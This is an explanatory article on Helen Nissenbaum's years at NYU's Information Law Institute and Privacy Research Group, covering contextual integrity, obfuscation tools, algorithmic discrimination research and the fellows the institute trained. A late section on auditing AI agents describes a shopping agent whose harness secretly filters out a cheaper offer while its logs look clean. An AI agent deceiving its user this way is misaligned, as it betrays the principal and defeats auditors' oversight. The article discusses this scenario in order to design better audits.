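# Helen Nissenbaum at New York University: the Information Law Institute and the Privacy Research Group

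## What were the Information Law Institute and the Privacy Research Group, and what was Nissenbaum's part in them?

The Information Law Institute (ILI) is a research centre at New York University's School of Law that studies information law, policy and technology. At its weekly meeting, the Privacy Research Group (PRG), people from law, computer science, philosophy and media studies discuss one another's unfinished work. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, founded the group and directed the institute for part of the 2010s. She has since moved to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, but both bodies still operate at NYU. The best-known idea from her years there is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy.

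Nissenbaum studied philosophy and mathematics at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and took a doctorate in philosophy at Stanford. According to *Helen Nissenbaum*, a biography on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's website, she was associate director of Princeton's Center for Human Values before joining NYU. At NYU, she was based in the department of Media, Culture, and Communication and also held an appointment in computer science and a fellowship at the law school's Information Law Institute.

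This is an unusual set of posts for a philosopher, but it suits her work on the values that designers build into computer systems, intentionally or not. EPIC mentions search engines, digital games and facial recognition among the systems she studied. Whether a search engine ranks websites fairly is a question for political philosophy, but answering it requires knowing how the ranking works, and a media department is a sensible place to study how the ranking affects the people who rely on it. She also helped write software, including TrackMeNot, a browser extension that protects users against profiling based on their web searches.

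### Directors and dates

The earliest date on record for the institute is 2000, when Yochai Benkler, then a law professor at NYU, became its director. He held the post until 2003, when he left for Yale. His articles from those years are mostly about open-source software, the regulation of radio spectrum and the idea of an information commons, rather than privacy. In 2006 he and Nissenbaum published an article on the ethics of collaborative projects such as open-source software.

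Nissenbaum was one of the institute's senior fellows for some years after Benkler left. ICTlogy's *Nissenbaum, Helen*, a bibliographic profile with no entry later than 2006, lists her under that title, as does the byline of her fall 2011 essay *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. The speaker's biography for her talk *Respect for Context* still lists her as a senior faculty fellow. That talk probably dates from 2012 or later, since its title repeats the name of a principle that the Obama White House announced in February 2012. She was the institute's director by the time the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE) posted a biography listing her 2015 book *Obfuscation*. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's undated *Members* page also lists her as director.

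So she took over between the fall of 2011 and about 2015. That range is slightly uncertain because academic biographies are often out of date. EPIC's, for example, has a Cornell Tech heading but still describes her book *Privacy in Context* as forthcoming in 2009.

These records do not establish the exact year Nissenbaum became director, or the years she joined NYU and founded the PRG. NYU Law's *People*, the institute's current roster, describes her as its former director and the group's founder but dates neither. It is also unclear who ran the institute between Benkler's departure and her appointment. The current faculty director is Katherine Strandburg, a law professor and former physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, and the roster gives no starting year for her.

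The missing date for the PRG matters more than the others. Nissenbaum published the main statements of contextual integrity between 2004 and 2010, and without the group's founding year it is unclear how much of that work its members could have discussed.

### Contextual integrity

People routinely tell doctors about their symptoms and banks about their debts without feeling wronged. They get upset when they find that this information has gone somewhere they did not expect. Nissenbaum explains this by arguing that every social setting, or context, has its own norms for how personal information should move. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its context and violates it otherwise.

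A complete description of an information flow specifies five parameters. Three are people or organisations: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender and the recipient. The fourth is the type of information, and the fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* gives the examples of information flowing confidentially, with notice, with consent, or because the law requires it. A magazine article that Zimmer (2007) quotes in *Economist on Contextual Integrity* adds information that someone receives in a commercial exchange or because they deserve it.

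In the 2011 essay Nissenbaum illustrates the theory with a physician who may share a patient's medical information with specialists but may not sell it to a marketing company. Written out in full, with a diagnosis as the information and an advertiser as the buyer, the two flows look like this:

| Parameter | Diagnosis goes to a specialist | Diagnosis goes to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | the patient | the patient |
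| Sender | the patient's doctor | the patient's doctor |
| Recipient | a specialist | an advertising company |
| Type of information | the diagnosis | the diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, as treatment requires | for payment |

Only the recipient and the transmission principle have changed. (If the specialist sold the diagnosis, the sender would change too.) The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both columns, so a rule that sorted information into "sensitive" and "harmless" would treat the two flows the same way. So would a rule that made the diagnosis private whenever the patient had told only a doctor, because it would prohibit the referral as well as the sale.

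Changing one parameter can be enough to make a flow of information objectionable. If the diagnosis went to a specialist who had no duty to keep it secret, only the transmission principle would differ from the first column, but most patients would object. The type of information can also make the difference. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who wants a colleague's help with a diagnosis and may pass on the patient's symptoms and family history, but not the patient's name. The theory therefore requires all five parameters, and a statement such as "The clinic shares diagnoses" is too incomplete to judge.

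In this scheme, consent is one transmission principle among many, which puts Nissenbaum at odds with notice and consent, the usual American approach to privacy online. Under that approach, a company may do more or less what it likes with personal data if it tells people and they agree. Nissenbaum thinks the shorter notices and better choices that many critics want cannot work, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow, condition and exception is too long for anyone to read or understand, but one short enough to read leaves out details that would affect a person's decision, such as who the company's business partners are and what they have promised to do with the data.

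Patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand, and few people call that a sham. Nissenbaum argues that they sign because they trust the training, licensing and professional codes behind the surgeon. A website's privacy policy has no such system behind it, so consent is the user's only protection. Medical consent works because substantive norms already limit what a doctor may ask for, and she wants similar limits on what websites may ask for.

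This argument relies heavily on settled norms, and critics have objected that norms can be unjust, that people disagree about them, and that a new technology may arrive before any have formed. Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point, to be tested against general moral and political principles and against the purposes of the context itself, such as healing in medicine. On new technology, she replies that the internet is not a separate context, so the norms of banking still apply when someone banks online. That seems right for banks and pharmacies, but it gives much less guidance for social networks and sites that aggregate other sites, which she describes as more novel and which have no obvious offline counterpart to supply norms.

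### From a law review to a logic

The theory of contextual integrity grew out of a narrower problem, that of privacy in public. Nissenbaum (1998) traces the phrase "privacy in public" to an article she had published the year before. Older theories mostly protected secrets, private places or intimate matters, so they gave little protection to someone recorded by cameras on an ordinary street. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, published in the *Washington Law Review*, Nissenbaum (2004) addressed this problem, using shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics as examples, and proposed contextual integrity as a new benchmark.

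She built it on the work of Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who argued that different social goods belong to different "spheres", each with its own principle of distribution. Money may properly buy a car, but not a court verdict. Walzer calls it tyranny when people use an advantage in one sphere to gain control of another. Nissenbaum applied the same idea to information, and used the word "tyranny" in a law review article about shopper cards and cameras.

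The 2004 version of contextual integrity had two kinds of norm, according to Zimmer's 2005 summary. Norms of appropriateness governed what information it was fitting to reveal in a context, and norms of flow, or distribution, governed where the information could go next. Breaking either kind violated contextual integrity. This version did not yet have the five parameters in their later form. The transmission principle later covered much of what the norms of flow had governed.

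Nissenbaum then worked with three computer scientists at Stanford, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and John Mitchell, to find out whether a machine could check such norms. They used temporal logic, which has operators for past and future events. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) set out to formalise only "some aspects" of the theory, chiefly the norms on transmitting information.

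A norm looks quite different once someone has written it this way. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy, bars a bank from disclosing a customer's personal information unless it gives, or has already given, the customer notice. Zimmer reproduces a logical version of this rule that *The Economist* printed in January 2007. In symbols, it comes to:

$$\text{send}(b, t, \textit{info}) \rightarrow P\,\text{send}(b, c, \textit{notice}) \lor F\,\text{send}(b, c, \textit{notice})$$

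Here *b* is the bank, *t* a third party and *c* the customer. *P* means "at some earlier time" and *F* means "at some later time". If the bank sends the information to the third party, it has already sent the customer a notice or will eventually send one.

A program can check each message in the bank's log against the rule. If the bank passes on a customer's details on Monday without ever having sent a notice, it hasn't yet broken the rule. It must now send the customer a notice, and sending one on Friday would meet that requirement. Writing the rule out also makes it clear that "eventually" sets no deadline, which is easy to miss in English. No log, however long, could therefore prove that this bank broke the rule.

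Barth and colleagues call norms about allowed actions positive and norms about disallowed actions negative; the bank's rule is negative. They found that their model could express many of the privacy provisions in this act and in two other US laws, HIPAA (on health information) and COPPA (on children's data online). The model also lets people use standard procedures for temporal logic to answer several practical questions, including how an organisation's policy relates to a legal standard. Computer scientists later encoded all the requirements in HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley that concern the transmission of information, except for sections that were too abstract.

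The logic cannot distinguish good norms from bad ones, so that task remained with philosophy. The formula accurately captures the bank's rule, even though the rule is a form of notice-based regulation, which Nissenbaum considers inadequate. A later project that also built on contextual integrity, supported by the National Science Foundation, had a research team of three computer scientists and one philosopher, according to the grants database Grantome.

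*Privacy in Context*, which Stanford University Press published at the turn of 2010, is the fullest account of the theory. In it, Nissenbaum rejects both standard definitions of the right to privacy, as control over information about oneself and as restricted access to that information. She writes that people care most about "ensuring that it flows appropriately". In an endorsement on the publisher's website, the legal scholar Ian Kerr singles out her case against dividing the world into public and private.

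Accounts differ on whether the theory defines privacy. In an overview for the Ars Electronica festival, Nissenbaum (2007) said she was not proposing a full definition of privacy, only a framework for evaluating flows of personal information. Malkin (2023), introducing the theory to security professionals, says it does provide a definition.

Work on the computational side continued at NYU. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, derived the norms from computer users' own expectations instead of statutes and encoded them in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Such work has since spread well beyond the university. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, points to a benchmark that uses the theory to test what language models reveal from memory.

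### The move to Cornell Tech

The 2016 paper lists Nissenbaum at NYU. A December 2017 monograph by Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum (2017), *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, lists her at both Cornell Tech and her old NYU department, so she moved between the two publications. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech* (2022), the Digital Life Initiative, the research programme she started at Cornell Tech, dates to 2017. It studies the ethics, policy and politics of digital technology and its effect on quality of life. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Helen Nissenbaum* describes her as the initiative's founding director and a professor of information science.

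Nissenbaum has kept her ties with NYU. The institute's roster for 2026–27 lists her under affiliated faculty as "Faculty Partner, PRG Founder". The institute's research director is Sebastian Benthall, first author of the 2017 monograph. The PRG still meets, though she no longer runs it; NYU Law's *Privacy Research Group* lists a session for November 4, 2026. NYU Law's *Privacy and Data Collection*, a list of the institute's publications, includes a 2025 article she wrote with Kirsten Martin and Vitaly Shmatikov on large technology companies' privacy promises, and another with Salomé Viljoen and Strandburg, the institute's current director.

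## How did the weekly meetings and public conferences work, and what came out of them?

The PRG meets weekly during term. Members discuss "early-stage work in progress", according to NYU Law, so the group generally admits only researchers and students who can commit to taking part regularly. Anyone else can join a mailing list.

Some sessions are about the news. In March 2017, three members led a discussion of smart toys, leaked documents about CIA surveillance, and the government's attempt to obtain Amazon Echo recordings for a criminal trial. Students in the group can become student fellows, who write about privacy news for the public on the institute's student blog. In an October 2024 roundup, the Privacy Research Group (2024) covered a federal rule on consumers' financial data, California's draft rules on hiring software, and a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had spent months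 talking to chatbots.

Authors can bring unfinished work to the PRG and return with a later version. A public lecture is better suited to a finished argument, because most of the audience are new to the project and few will hear the next version. Yafit Lev-Aretz presented "Data Philanthropy" to the group in February 2016 and again that November. In September 2021 the calendar listed a talk by the law professor Ari Waldman as "Misinformation Project in Need of Pithy", apparently a placeholder missing the word "title". Because members come from different disciplines, a lawyer can tell a computer scientist that a statute doesn't work the way the draft assumes, and a computer scientist can correct a lawyer's technical assumptions. The calendar gives titles and some abstracts, but no record of what members said.

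The calendar runs from fall 2012 to fall 2026, long enough to show how the group's subjects changed. In the count below, a title matches if it contains "data mining", "algorithm" or "algorithmic", "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The total includes every dated entry, even sessions on news or organisation.

| Academic year | Dated entries | Matching titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 24 | 0 |
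| 2016–17 | 25 | 1 |
| 2018–19 | 23 | 6 |
| 2025–26 | 21 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the rule is crude. It misses a February 2017 talk on "deep learning", which would raise that year's count to two, and an October 2025 talk called "Hallucinating Deregulation". Still, the rise came before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the share in 2025–26 was about the same as in 2018–19.

### "How Data Mining Discriminates"

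The first matching title in the calendar is "How Data Mining Discriminates," which Solon Barocas presented on April 16, 2014. He was writing the paper with Andrew Selbst, an ILI fellow in 2012–13. They released a draft later that year, and the *California Law Review* published the final version as "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (Barocas and Selbst 2016).

Data mining means finding patterns in past records and using them to make predictions. Its advocates hoped it would remove human prejudice from decisions such as hiring. Barocas and Selbst reply that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with", and they explain how bias gets in even when nobody intends it.

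Suppose a chain of shops wants software to rank job applicants. Because no database measures who is a "good employee", somebody must first decide what the software should predict, which might be length of service. If women have tended to leave early because the chain treats mothers badly, the software will correctly predict that women will leave sooner and rank them lower.

The software then needs labelled past examples. If the labels are managers' ratings, it learns the managers' prejudices along with their judgement. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in November 2014, retells the paper's example of St George's Hospital, which built a program to copy its staff's decisions on medical school applicants. The program agreed with the staff 90 to 95 percent of the time and reproduced the racism and sexism in their decisions.

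The features, meaning the facts the software has about each applicant, can also cause mistakes. If the only feature is the university someone attended, the software will treat all graduates of a less prestigious university alike and overlook the best of them. These mistakes will affect members of a minority more if they attend such universities more often.

Better data would help with that problem, but it can make the problem of proxies worse. Deleting race from the records achieves little if other facts, such as a postcode, stand in for it. Grimmelmann imagines software working out national origin from birth year, car colour and favourite brand of potato chip. A postcode might also predict lateness, because of a long commute, which would make it both a legitimate criterion and a proxy for race. In some contexts, Barocas and Selbst write, data miners "will never be able to disentangle legitimate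 and proscribed criteria".

Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a rejected applicant can allege disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment generally requires showing that the employer meant to discriminate, and in this example nobody did. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 50 men and 30 women, the women's selection rate is 60 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that federal guidelines use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact.

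The chain can then defend its software as a business necessity by showing that the scores predict job performance. Barocas and Selbst's central legal point is that this defence will often succeed, even if the correlations come from past prejudice, because data mining exists to find such correlations. The women could still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the chain refuses to adopt, but this would be hard because they probably cannot inspect the software. An employer who does mean to discriminate can exploit the same difficulty by hiding the bias in the data.

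In the post *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), the data scientist who writes the blog mathbabe summarized Barocas and Selbst's conclusion as saying that existing laws "are not equipped." Their article argues, a little less strongly, that the doctrine often fails. It analyzes legal rules and doesn't measure how many employers' systems discriminate. Its most difficult question is what discrimination law is for. An accurate model that doesn't use race as an input may be acceptable if the aim is to stop employers from judging people by their group, but it may not be if the aim is to end the lower standing of disadvantaged groups, because the model carries old disadvantages forward. Barocas and Selbst doubt that a small amendment to Title VII could settle this.

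The PRG heard the argument before the draft was released, as the group is meant to do, but the calendar does not record what the discussion changed. Grimmelmann associates the article with an "NYU School" of internet scholars led by Nissenbaum. Part of the credit belongs to Princeton, because he also sees in the article a "Princeton School" around the computer scientist Ed Felten, and Barocas was at Princeton by the time the draft came out.

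### Hiding among decoys

Nissenbaum's work on obfuscation started well before the calendar begins. She and Daniel Howe, an artist and programmer, released the browser extension TrackMeNot in August 2006. The US Justice Department had recently gone to court for Google's search records, and AOL had just published the queries of 650,000 users. The credits on the TrackMeNot website include NYU's computer science department but not the ILI, so this was Nissenbaum's project, which the institute later took up.

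The extension leaves a person's searches visible and surrounds them with fake ones. Someone who looks up the symptoms of diabetes also appears to look up a football result, a film and a senator. The search engine records every query but cannot separate the real ones from the fake ones if the decoys are good enough.

The original release drew its decoy searches from a fixed list of words, so any search with a word from outside the list had to be real. In *TrackMeNot*, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) described a redesign that takes phrases from news feeds and imitates the timing of the user's own searches. In the mode that uses fewer decoys, the decoys come from the same broad topics as the real queries. The search engine can then detect an interest in health, for example, but cannot identify the genuine health queries. Concealing the topics as well requires many more decoys.

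Security experts were scathing about the first version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called it "wholly ineffective" and referred readers to Bruce Schneier. In a 2006 post on his blog, Schneier on Security, he pointed out that the word list included "bomb" and "rape", which were likely to attract the attention users wanted to avoid. He also calculated that one query every twelve seconds would add up to 2,400 in an eight-hour day, wasting about 60 megabytes of traffic.

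The answer to the bandwidth objection is convincing, at least for individual users, because by 2011 connections had improved and some advertisements on an ordinary web page used more data than a decoy query.

Their answer on machine learning is weaker. Other researchers had trained software to filter out the decoys. Toubiana and colleagues objected that the software also discarded, on average, half of the real searches. They added that the researchers had used default settings and never restarted their browsers, which kept TrackMeNot from refreshing its vocabulary. But half of someone's searches may be enough for a search engine to build an advertising profile. A year later, in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) grouped queries by meaning and identified what they called a "nontrivial subset" of the real ones.

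Toubiana and colleagues also argued that TrackMeNot protects people who have never installed it, since anyone could say that an embarrassing query was a decoy. This excuse works only if the search engine doesn't know who uses the extension. In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Howe concedes that a search engine can easily notice the unusual number of queries, though he adds that noticing them differs from filtering them out. If he is right about detection, the excuse would do little for people without the extension.

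Howe later developed AdNauseam, released in 2014, with Nissenbaum's help. It hides the advertisements on a page and quietly clicks on all of them, so that the clicks reveal nothing about the user's tastes. It is also a protest, intended to make advertisers distrust the networks that charge them for clicks. Howe notes that protest and protection can conflict, because decoys that nobody can detect don't work as a protest. Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome extension store in 2017. It has also blocked TrackMeNot there and told users that the extension contained malware, which the developers deny.

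The ILI held a symposium on obfuscation on February 15, 2014. Four days later the PRG heard a report on it, with demonstrations of some of the tools. Nissenbaum and Finn Brunton, a media scholar at NYU, published *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* in 2015, and the institute held an international workshop on the subject in April 2017.

Brunton and Nissenbaum had to answer the objection that obfuscation is dishonest. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an article adapted from their book, they point to an imbalance of power. Data collectors can affect a person's chances of getting a job or a loan, and refusing to be tracked means giving up much of ordinary life. They argue that people in that position may reasonably resist with the means they have. This argument works better for TrackMeNot than for AdNauseam, whose false clicks can raise costs for a small advertiser who has no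 power over anybody.

Brunton and Nissenbaum also set a lower standard of success than their critics did. Their earlier paper *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* counts false data as obfuscation even if it only makes sorting good data from bad slower or more expensive. By that standard, an imperfect tool can still be worthwhile. Schneier remained sceptical, but he wrote in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019), on Schneier on Security, that against commercial surveillance "it might be enough." Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of the book, call the result "second-best" privacy and would rather have rules and product designs that make data collection safe. Brunton and Nissenbaum themselves offer obfuscation as an addition to law and stronger technical protections.

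### The conferences turn to algorithms

The institute held conferences on algorithms before its weekly talks covered them. Governing Algorithms took place in May 2013, at the end of an academic year in which no PRG talk title mentioned algorithms. Algorithms and Accountability followed in February 2015, AI Now in July 2016, and Algorithms and Explanations in April 2017. Throughout this period the institute also held events on privacy, covering student records, government access to data in the cloud, and privacy and property.

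NYU School of Law lists these conferences by title and date but does not name the organisers. Barocas, Sophie Hood and Malte Ziewitz, who all also spoke at the PRG, wrote the discussion paper for Governing Algorithms. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, which the institute hosted with the White House. It dealt with the near-term social and economic effects of AI. It is less clear who organised the 2015 and 2017 events.

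Nissenbaum's part in all four conferences is also unclear. She had become the institute's director by about 2015, so the 2015 and 2016 conferences probably took place under her, but she may not have planned them. The 2017 conference took place while she was moving to Cornell Tech.

Several conference subjects came up earlier in the weekly meetings. Katherine Strandburg spoke to the PRG on machine learning and "the value of explanation" eleven weeks before the Algorithms and Explanations conference. Ira Rubinstein presented "Privacy Localism" in March 2017, and the institute held a conference with that title in November. Eli Siems discussed trade secrets and access to source code in criminal cases in February 2018, nine months before a conference on trade secrets and algorithmic systems. The dates don't prove that the talks led to the conferences, but they are consistent with the group trying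 out subjects in private first. Sebastian Benthall, the institute's research director, made such a link explicit in the abstract for his April 2026 talk, where he wrote that the research was helping to set the agenda for a workshop that June.

### Privacy, and AI agents with duties

Most of the group's recent talks are still about privacy or the regulation of technology companies. In February 2026 Thijmen van Gend and Seda Gürses presented a study of Sidewalk, a network that Amazon created by remotely updating Echo and Ring devices in people's homes. They found that privacy-enhancing technology had helped Amazon extend its power by letting the company make narrow promises to device owners while building a network that covers 90 percent of the US population. In September Aileen Nielsen compared the privacy laws of 23 states. In the median provision defining a term or granting a consumer right,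 about 90 percent of the text also appeared in another state's law. For provisions that impose obligations on companies, the figure was about 80 percent.

The June 2026 workshop was on fiduciary duties and AI. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act with care and put the client's interests first. The Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law*, an outline of its research programme, asks how AI systems that act for people could meet the same duties. One reason it gives is that users cannot meaningfully consent to a contract with an AI whose tasks they don't understand. Nissenbaum has long made a similar complaint about privacy policies.

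The law school organised the workshop with the GliaNet Alliance. NYU School of Law's programme, *Fiduciary Duties and AI*, lists speakers from universities, Consumer Reports, BlackRock and Docusign. Richards, the critic of obfuscation, spoke on AI loyalty, but Nissenbaum is not on the programme. The sessions covered whether AI systems are ready to take on fiduciary duties, who is liable when several companies supply parts of one system, and how a loyal AI service could make money. Participants could repeat outside the workshop what they heard, but not say who had said it. This rule encourages candour, much as the PRG's closed meetings do.

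On October 14, 2026, Benthall discussed with the PRG how to prove that an AI agent is careful and loyal. He first argued that if customers cannot tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, they have no reason to pay more for loyalty, and companies have little reason to supply it. Audits, quality labels and lawsuits could all help, but each requires someone to establish whether an agent is careful and loyal.

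Benthall argues that even a complete log of what an agent's AI model received and produced is not enough to show that the agent behaved properly. The log can show that the model did, but the agent also includes a "harness", the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its decisions.

Suppose a shopping agent's log shows that the model received three offers and chose the cheapest. The model did nothing wrong, but the harness may have removed a cheaper offer beforehand because the seller paid no commission. The log would be identical if no cheaper offer had existed, so collecting more logs of the same kind won't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one.

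Benthall reaches this conclusion with structural causal models, which represent how the parts of a system affect one another and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. In the shopping example, an auditor who knew how the harness worked could add a cheaper offer from a seller that pays no commission and check whether it reached the model. Benthall therefore argues that auditors and customers need information about the structure of the harness and the agent's environment. A log that also covered the harness's filtering would expose this particular trick, but someone would have to know the filter existed to log it.

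*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, an independent paper from May 2026, reaches a similar view by considering how to assign responsibility for harm. It argues that raw logs are not enough to estimate how likely an outcome was given what the system did, and that developers must document how the components affect one another, and do so before anything goes wrong. According to the paper, developers currently combine tools and agents without recording those dependencies.

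## Whom did NYU train and host, and who paid for it?

NYU Law's list of former ILI fellows has 59 names, but their ties to the institute varied widely. Michael Zimmer was writing a dissertation under Nissenbaum. Andrew Selbst came for a year straight after law school. Jonathan Zittrain, already a prominent scholar of internet law, is listed only for spring 2008. The list omits Joseph Reagle, although Nissenbaum chaired his dissertation committee.

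The table below gives each person's main ties. Chairing someone's dissertation is good evidence of having trained them. A fellowship is weaker evidence, and a talk at the PRG is hardly any, since the speakers included Microsoft's general counsel.

| Name | Tie to Nissenbaum or the institute | Dates | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Zimmer | Nissenbaum's doctoral student; ILI fellow | Fellow 2004–07, PhD 2007 | Marquette University |
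| Joseph Reagle | Nissenbaum's doctoral student | PhD 2008 | Northeastern University |
| Luke Stark | Nissenbaum's doctoral student; ILI fellow | Fellow 2012–16, PhD 2016 | Western University |
| Solon Barocas | Doctoral student in her department; ILI student fellow | Fellow 2007–12 | Microsoft Research |
| Travis Hall | Doctoral student in her department; PRG speaker | Talk in 2012 | Center for Democracy & Technology |
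| Joseph Lorenzo Hall | Nissenbaum's postdoc; ILI fellow | 2011–12 | Internet Society |
| Andrew Selbst | ILI fellow | 2011–12 | UCLA |
| Joris van Hoboken | ILI fellow | 2013–16 | University of Amsterdam |
| Seda Gürses | ILI fellow | 2013–15 | TU Delft |
| Elana Zeide | ILI fellow | 2013–15 | University of Nebraska |
| Karen Levy | ILI fellow | 2014–16 | Cornell University |
| Yan Shvartzshnaider | PRG speaker; Nissenbaum's co-author | Talks 2016–19 | York University, Toronto |

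Zimmer (2006), in *NSF Dissertation Improvement Grant*, thanked Nissenbaum as his dissertation chair. Reagle (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists her as his committee chair, and NYU Center for the Humanities' *Luke Stark* describes Stark as a doctoral candidate under her supervision. Nissenbaum may also have advised Barocas and Travis Hall, but their official biographies mention only the department. UC Irvine's *Solon Barocas* confirms that he was a student fellow at the institute and a member of the PRG.

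Selbst was a fellow in 2011–12, according to both the institute's list and his CV. The PRG's calendar wrongly lists him as a 2012–13 fellow, but he spent that year clerking for a federal judge in California. The dates for Levy, van Hoboken, Gürses and Zeide come from the institute's list. The calendar is consistent with those dates, since all four gave talks during their fellowships. Levy had first spoken in September 2012, two years before her fellowship began, on the regulation of American truckers.

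Fellows pursued their own research, worked on joint projects with NYU faculty and helped to organise events. In its call for 2013–14, the institute sought people working on privacy law and policy. Strandburg's *NYU Information Law Institute Research Fellowships for 2018-19* also favoured applicants interested in algorithms and automated decisions. That call required fellows to attend the PRG every week and offered them one year, with a possible second.

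The institute lists a later post for 49 former fellows, and 41 of those posts are at universities. That share overstates what the training achieved, because the 41 include people like Zittrain who were already professors when they came. Only one of the 49, Barocas, is listed at a technology company.

### From data mining to a conference on fairness

Barocas's dissertation, *Data Mining: Ethics, Ethos, Episteme*, tries to explain why it can feel like a violation of privacy when, for example, a shop concludes that a customer is pregnant because she bought unscented lotion and vitamins. According to the abstract published by NYU Steinhardt, the school that includes the media department, he looked at cases where people did not know that an inference was possible and could not have reached it by their own reasoning. As a result, they could no longer anticipate what their behaviour might reveal.

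This case is awkward for contextual integrity because the theory's five parameters describe information passing from a sender to a recipient. The shopper knowingly gave the shop a record of what she bought, and the shop inferred that she was pregnant. Nobody sent it that fact, so anyone who wants to treat the inference as a flow must first decide who the sender was.

Barocas also pointed out that more accurate models are often more complex, and that the usual tests of accuracy can miss some kinds of bias. For example, if a company checks its hiring software against its managers' past decisions, software that copies their prejudices will score better. He argued that even a model limited to relevant qualifications would reproduce inequality.

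He developed this last argument with Selbst, who had designed circuits before he went to law school. Selbst told the IAPP for *How Big Data Discriminates* that the idea for "Big Data's Disparate Impact" came from a conversation with Barocas on a New York street. They probably met at the institute, where they overlapped in 2011–12. Selbst's own project as a fellow was closer to Nissenbaum's work. In February 2012 he presented "Contextual Expectations of Privacy" to the PRG. The article applies contextual integrity to the constitutional limits on police searches.

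The two kept working together, and in a 2023 article they turned from Title VII to consumer protection law. They argued that the Federal Trade Commission could use it against unfair AI where discrimination law falls short.

Barocas later co-founded the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Data & Society's *Solon Barocas*. Selbst spoke there in February 2018 and later served on its programme committee. He wrote "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", one of his papers for the 2019 conference, with computer scientists and a sociologist, a mix of disciplines much like that of a PRG meeting.

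The conference gave researchers on algorithmic fairness a regular place to publish, which a closed weekly workshop could not do. NYU deserves only part of the credit, because Barocas's fellowship had ended in 2012, he had since worked at Princeton, and he founded the conference with others.

### Asking people what they expect

Yan Shvartzshnaider's work is closer to contextual integrity than Barocas's. The institute does not list him as a fellow, but he spoke to the PRG at least four times between 2016 and 2019 and wrote with Nissenbaum about getting privacy norms from the public. In October 2016 he spoke on "Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms".

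The theory suits surveys because it breaks each flow of information into five parts. A researcher can ask whether it is acceptable for a smart lock to send its manufacturer the time the owner comes home, then repeat the question with the police in place of the manufacturer, or with the owner's consent added. If approval drops sharply when only the recipient changes, the recipient matters to the norm. In March 2018 Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe presented work to the PRG that used contextual integrity to discover norms for smart homes. A year later Shvartzshnaider was applying the theory to companies' privacy policies.

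Surveys can show what people expect, but not whether they should have to put up with it. People may accept a flow of information because they are used to it, so the moral evaluation still has to come from outside the surveys, just as it came from outside the temporal logic.

Shvartzshnaider has since made a related complaint about research on language models. In a 2025 position paper, he and Vasisht Duddu argued that much of this research invokes contextual integrity without following its basic principles, which can lead to wrong conclusions about privacy and badly designed protections. For example, a test that measures only whether a model reveals "sensitive" information does not really test contextual integrity, because it leaves out the recipient and the transmission principle. They also warned about ordinary experimental errors. A model may change its answer when the question is reworded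 or the options are reordered, and researchers who ignore this can mistake an effect of the wording for a privacy norm.

### Was there an "NYU School"?

Grimmelmann, the law professor who reviewed Barocas and Selbst's draft, had first written about an "NYU School" of internet studies four years earlier, in *Good Faith Scholarship*, an October 2010 Jotwell review of Reagle's book on Wikipedia. He called Nissenbaum the school's "unofficial dean" and described its work as "philosophically careful, intellectually critical, rich in detail, and humanely empathetic".

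Besides Nissenbaum and Reagle, Grimmelmann named Zimmer, Siva Vaidhyanathan, Gabriella Coleman, Alexander Galloway and Gaia Bernstein. Only Reagle and Zimmer were Nissenbaum's doctoral students. Vaidhyanathan and Galloway sat on Zimmer's dissertation committee, and Coleman sat on Reagle's. Vaidhyanathan wrote about copyright, Coleman about hackers, and Galloway about how network protocols exert control. Bernstein, the only lawyer Grimmelmann named, was an ILI fellow in 2002–03, when Benkler was still the director.

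Grimmelmann's own phrase, "colleagues and students", is therefore more accurate than "school" if "school" suggests a teacher and her followers. The group was also mostly from the media department. The law institute's fellows became a larger part of it later, and Grimmelmann's second piece on the subject, which Jotwell published in 2014, praised two authors, one of whom was a lawyer.

The students tend to take one technology, study closely how people built and used it, and then ask what it does to those people. Reagle studied Wikipedia as an ethnographer. He connected its rule that articles must be neutral, which keeps editors from favouring any version of the truth, with its rule that editors should assume good faith, which keeps them from favouring any person. Stark traced the psychological tools behind mood-tracking apps. Travis Hall compared the tattooing of prisoners at Auschwitz, the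 US military's iris scans in Iraq and Afghanistan, and India's national identity programme. He argued that officials who are anxious about shifting identities turn to the body because it seems stable, but that the technology repeatedly fails to identify people as perfectly as promised.

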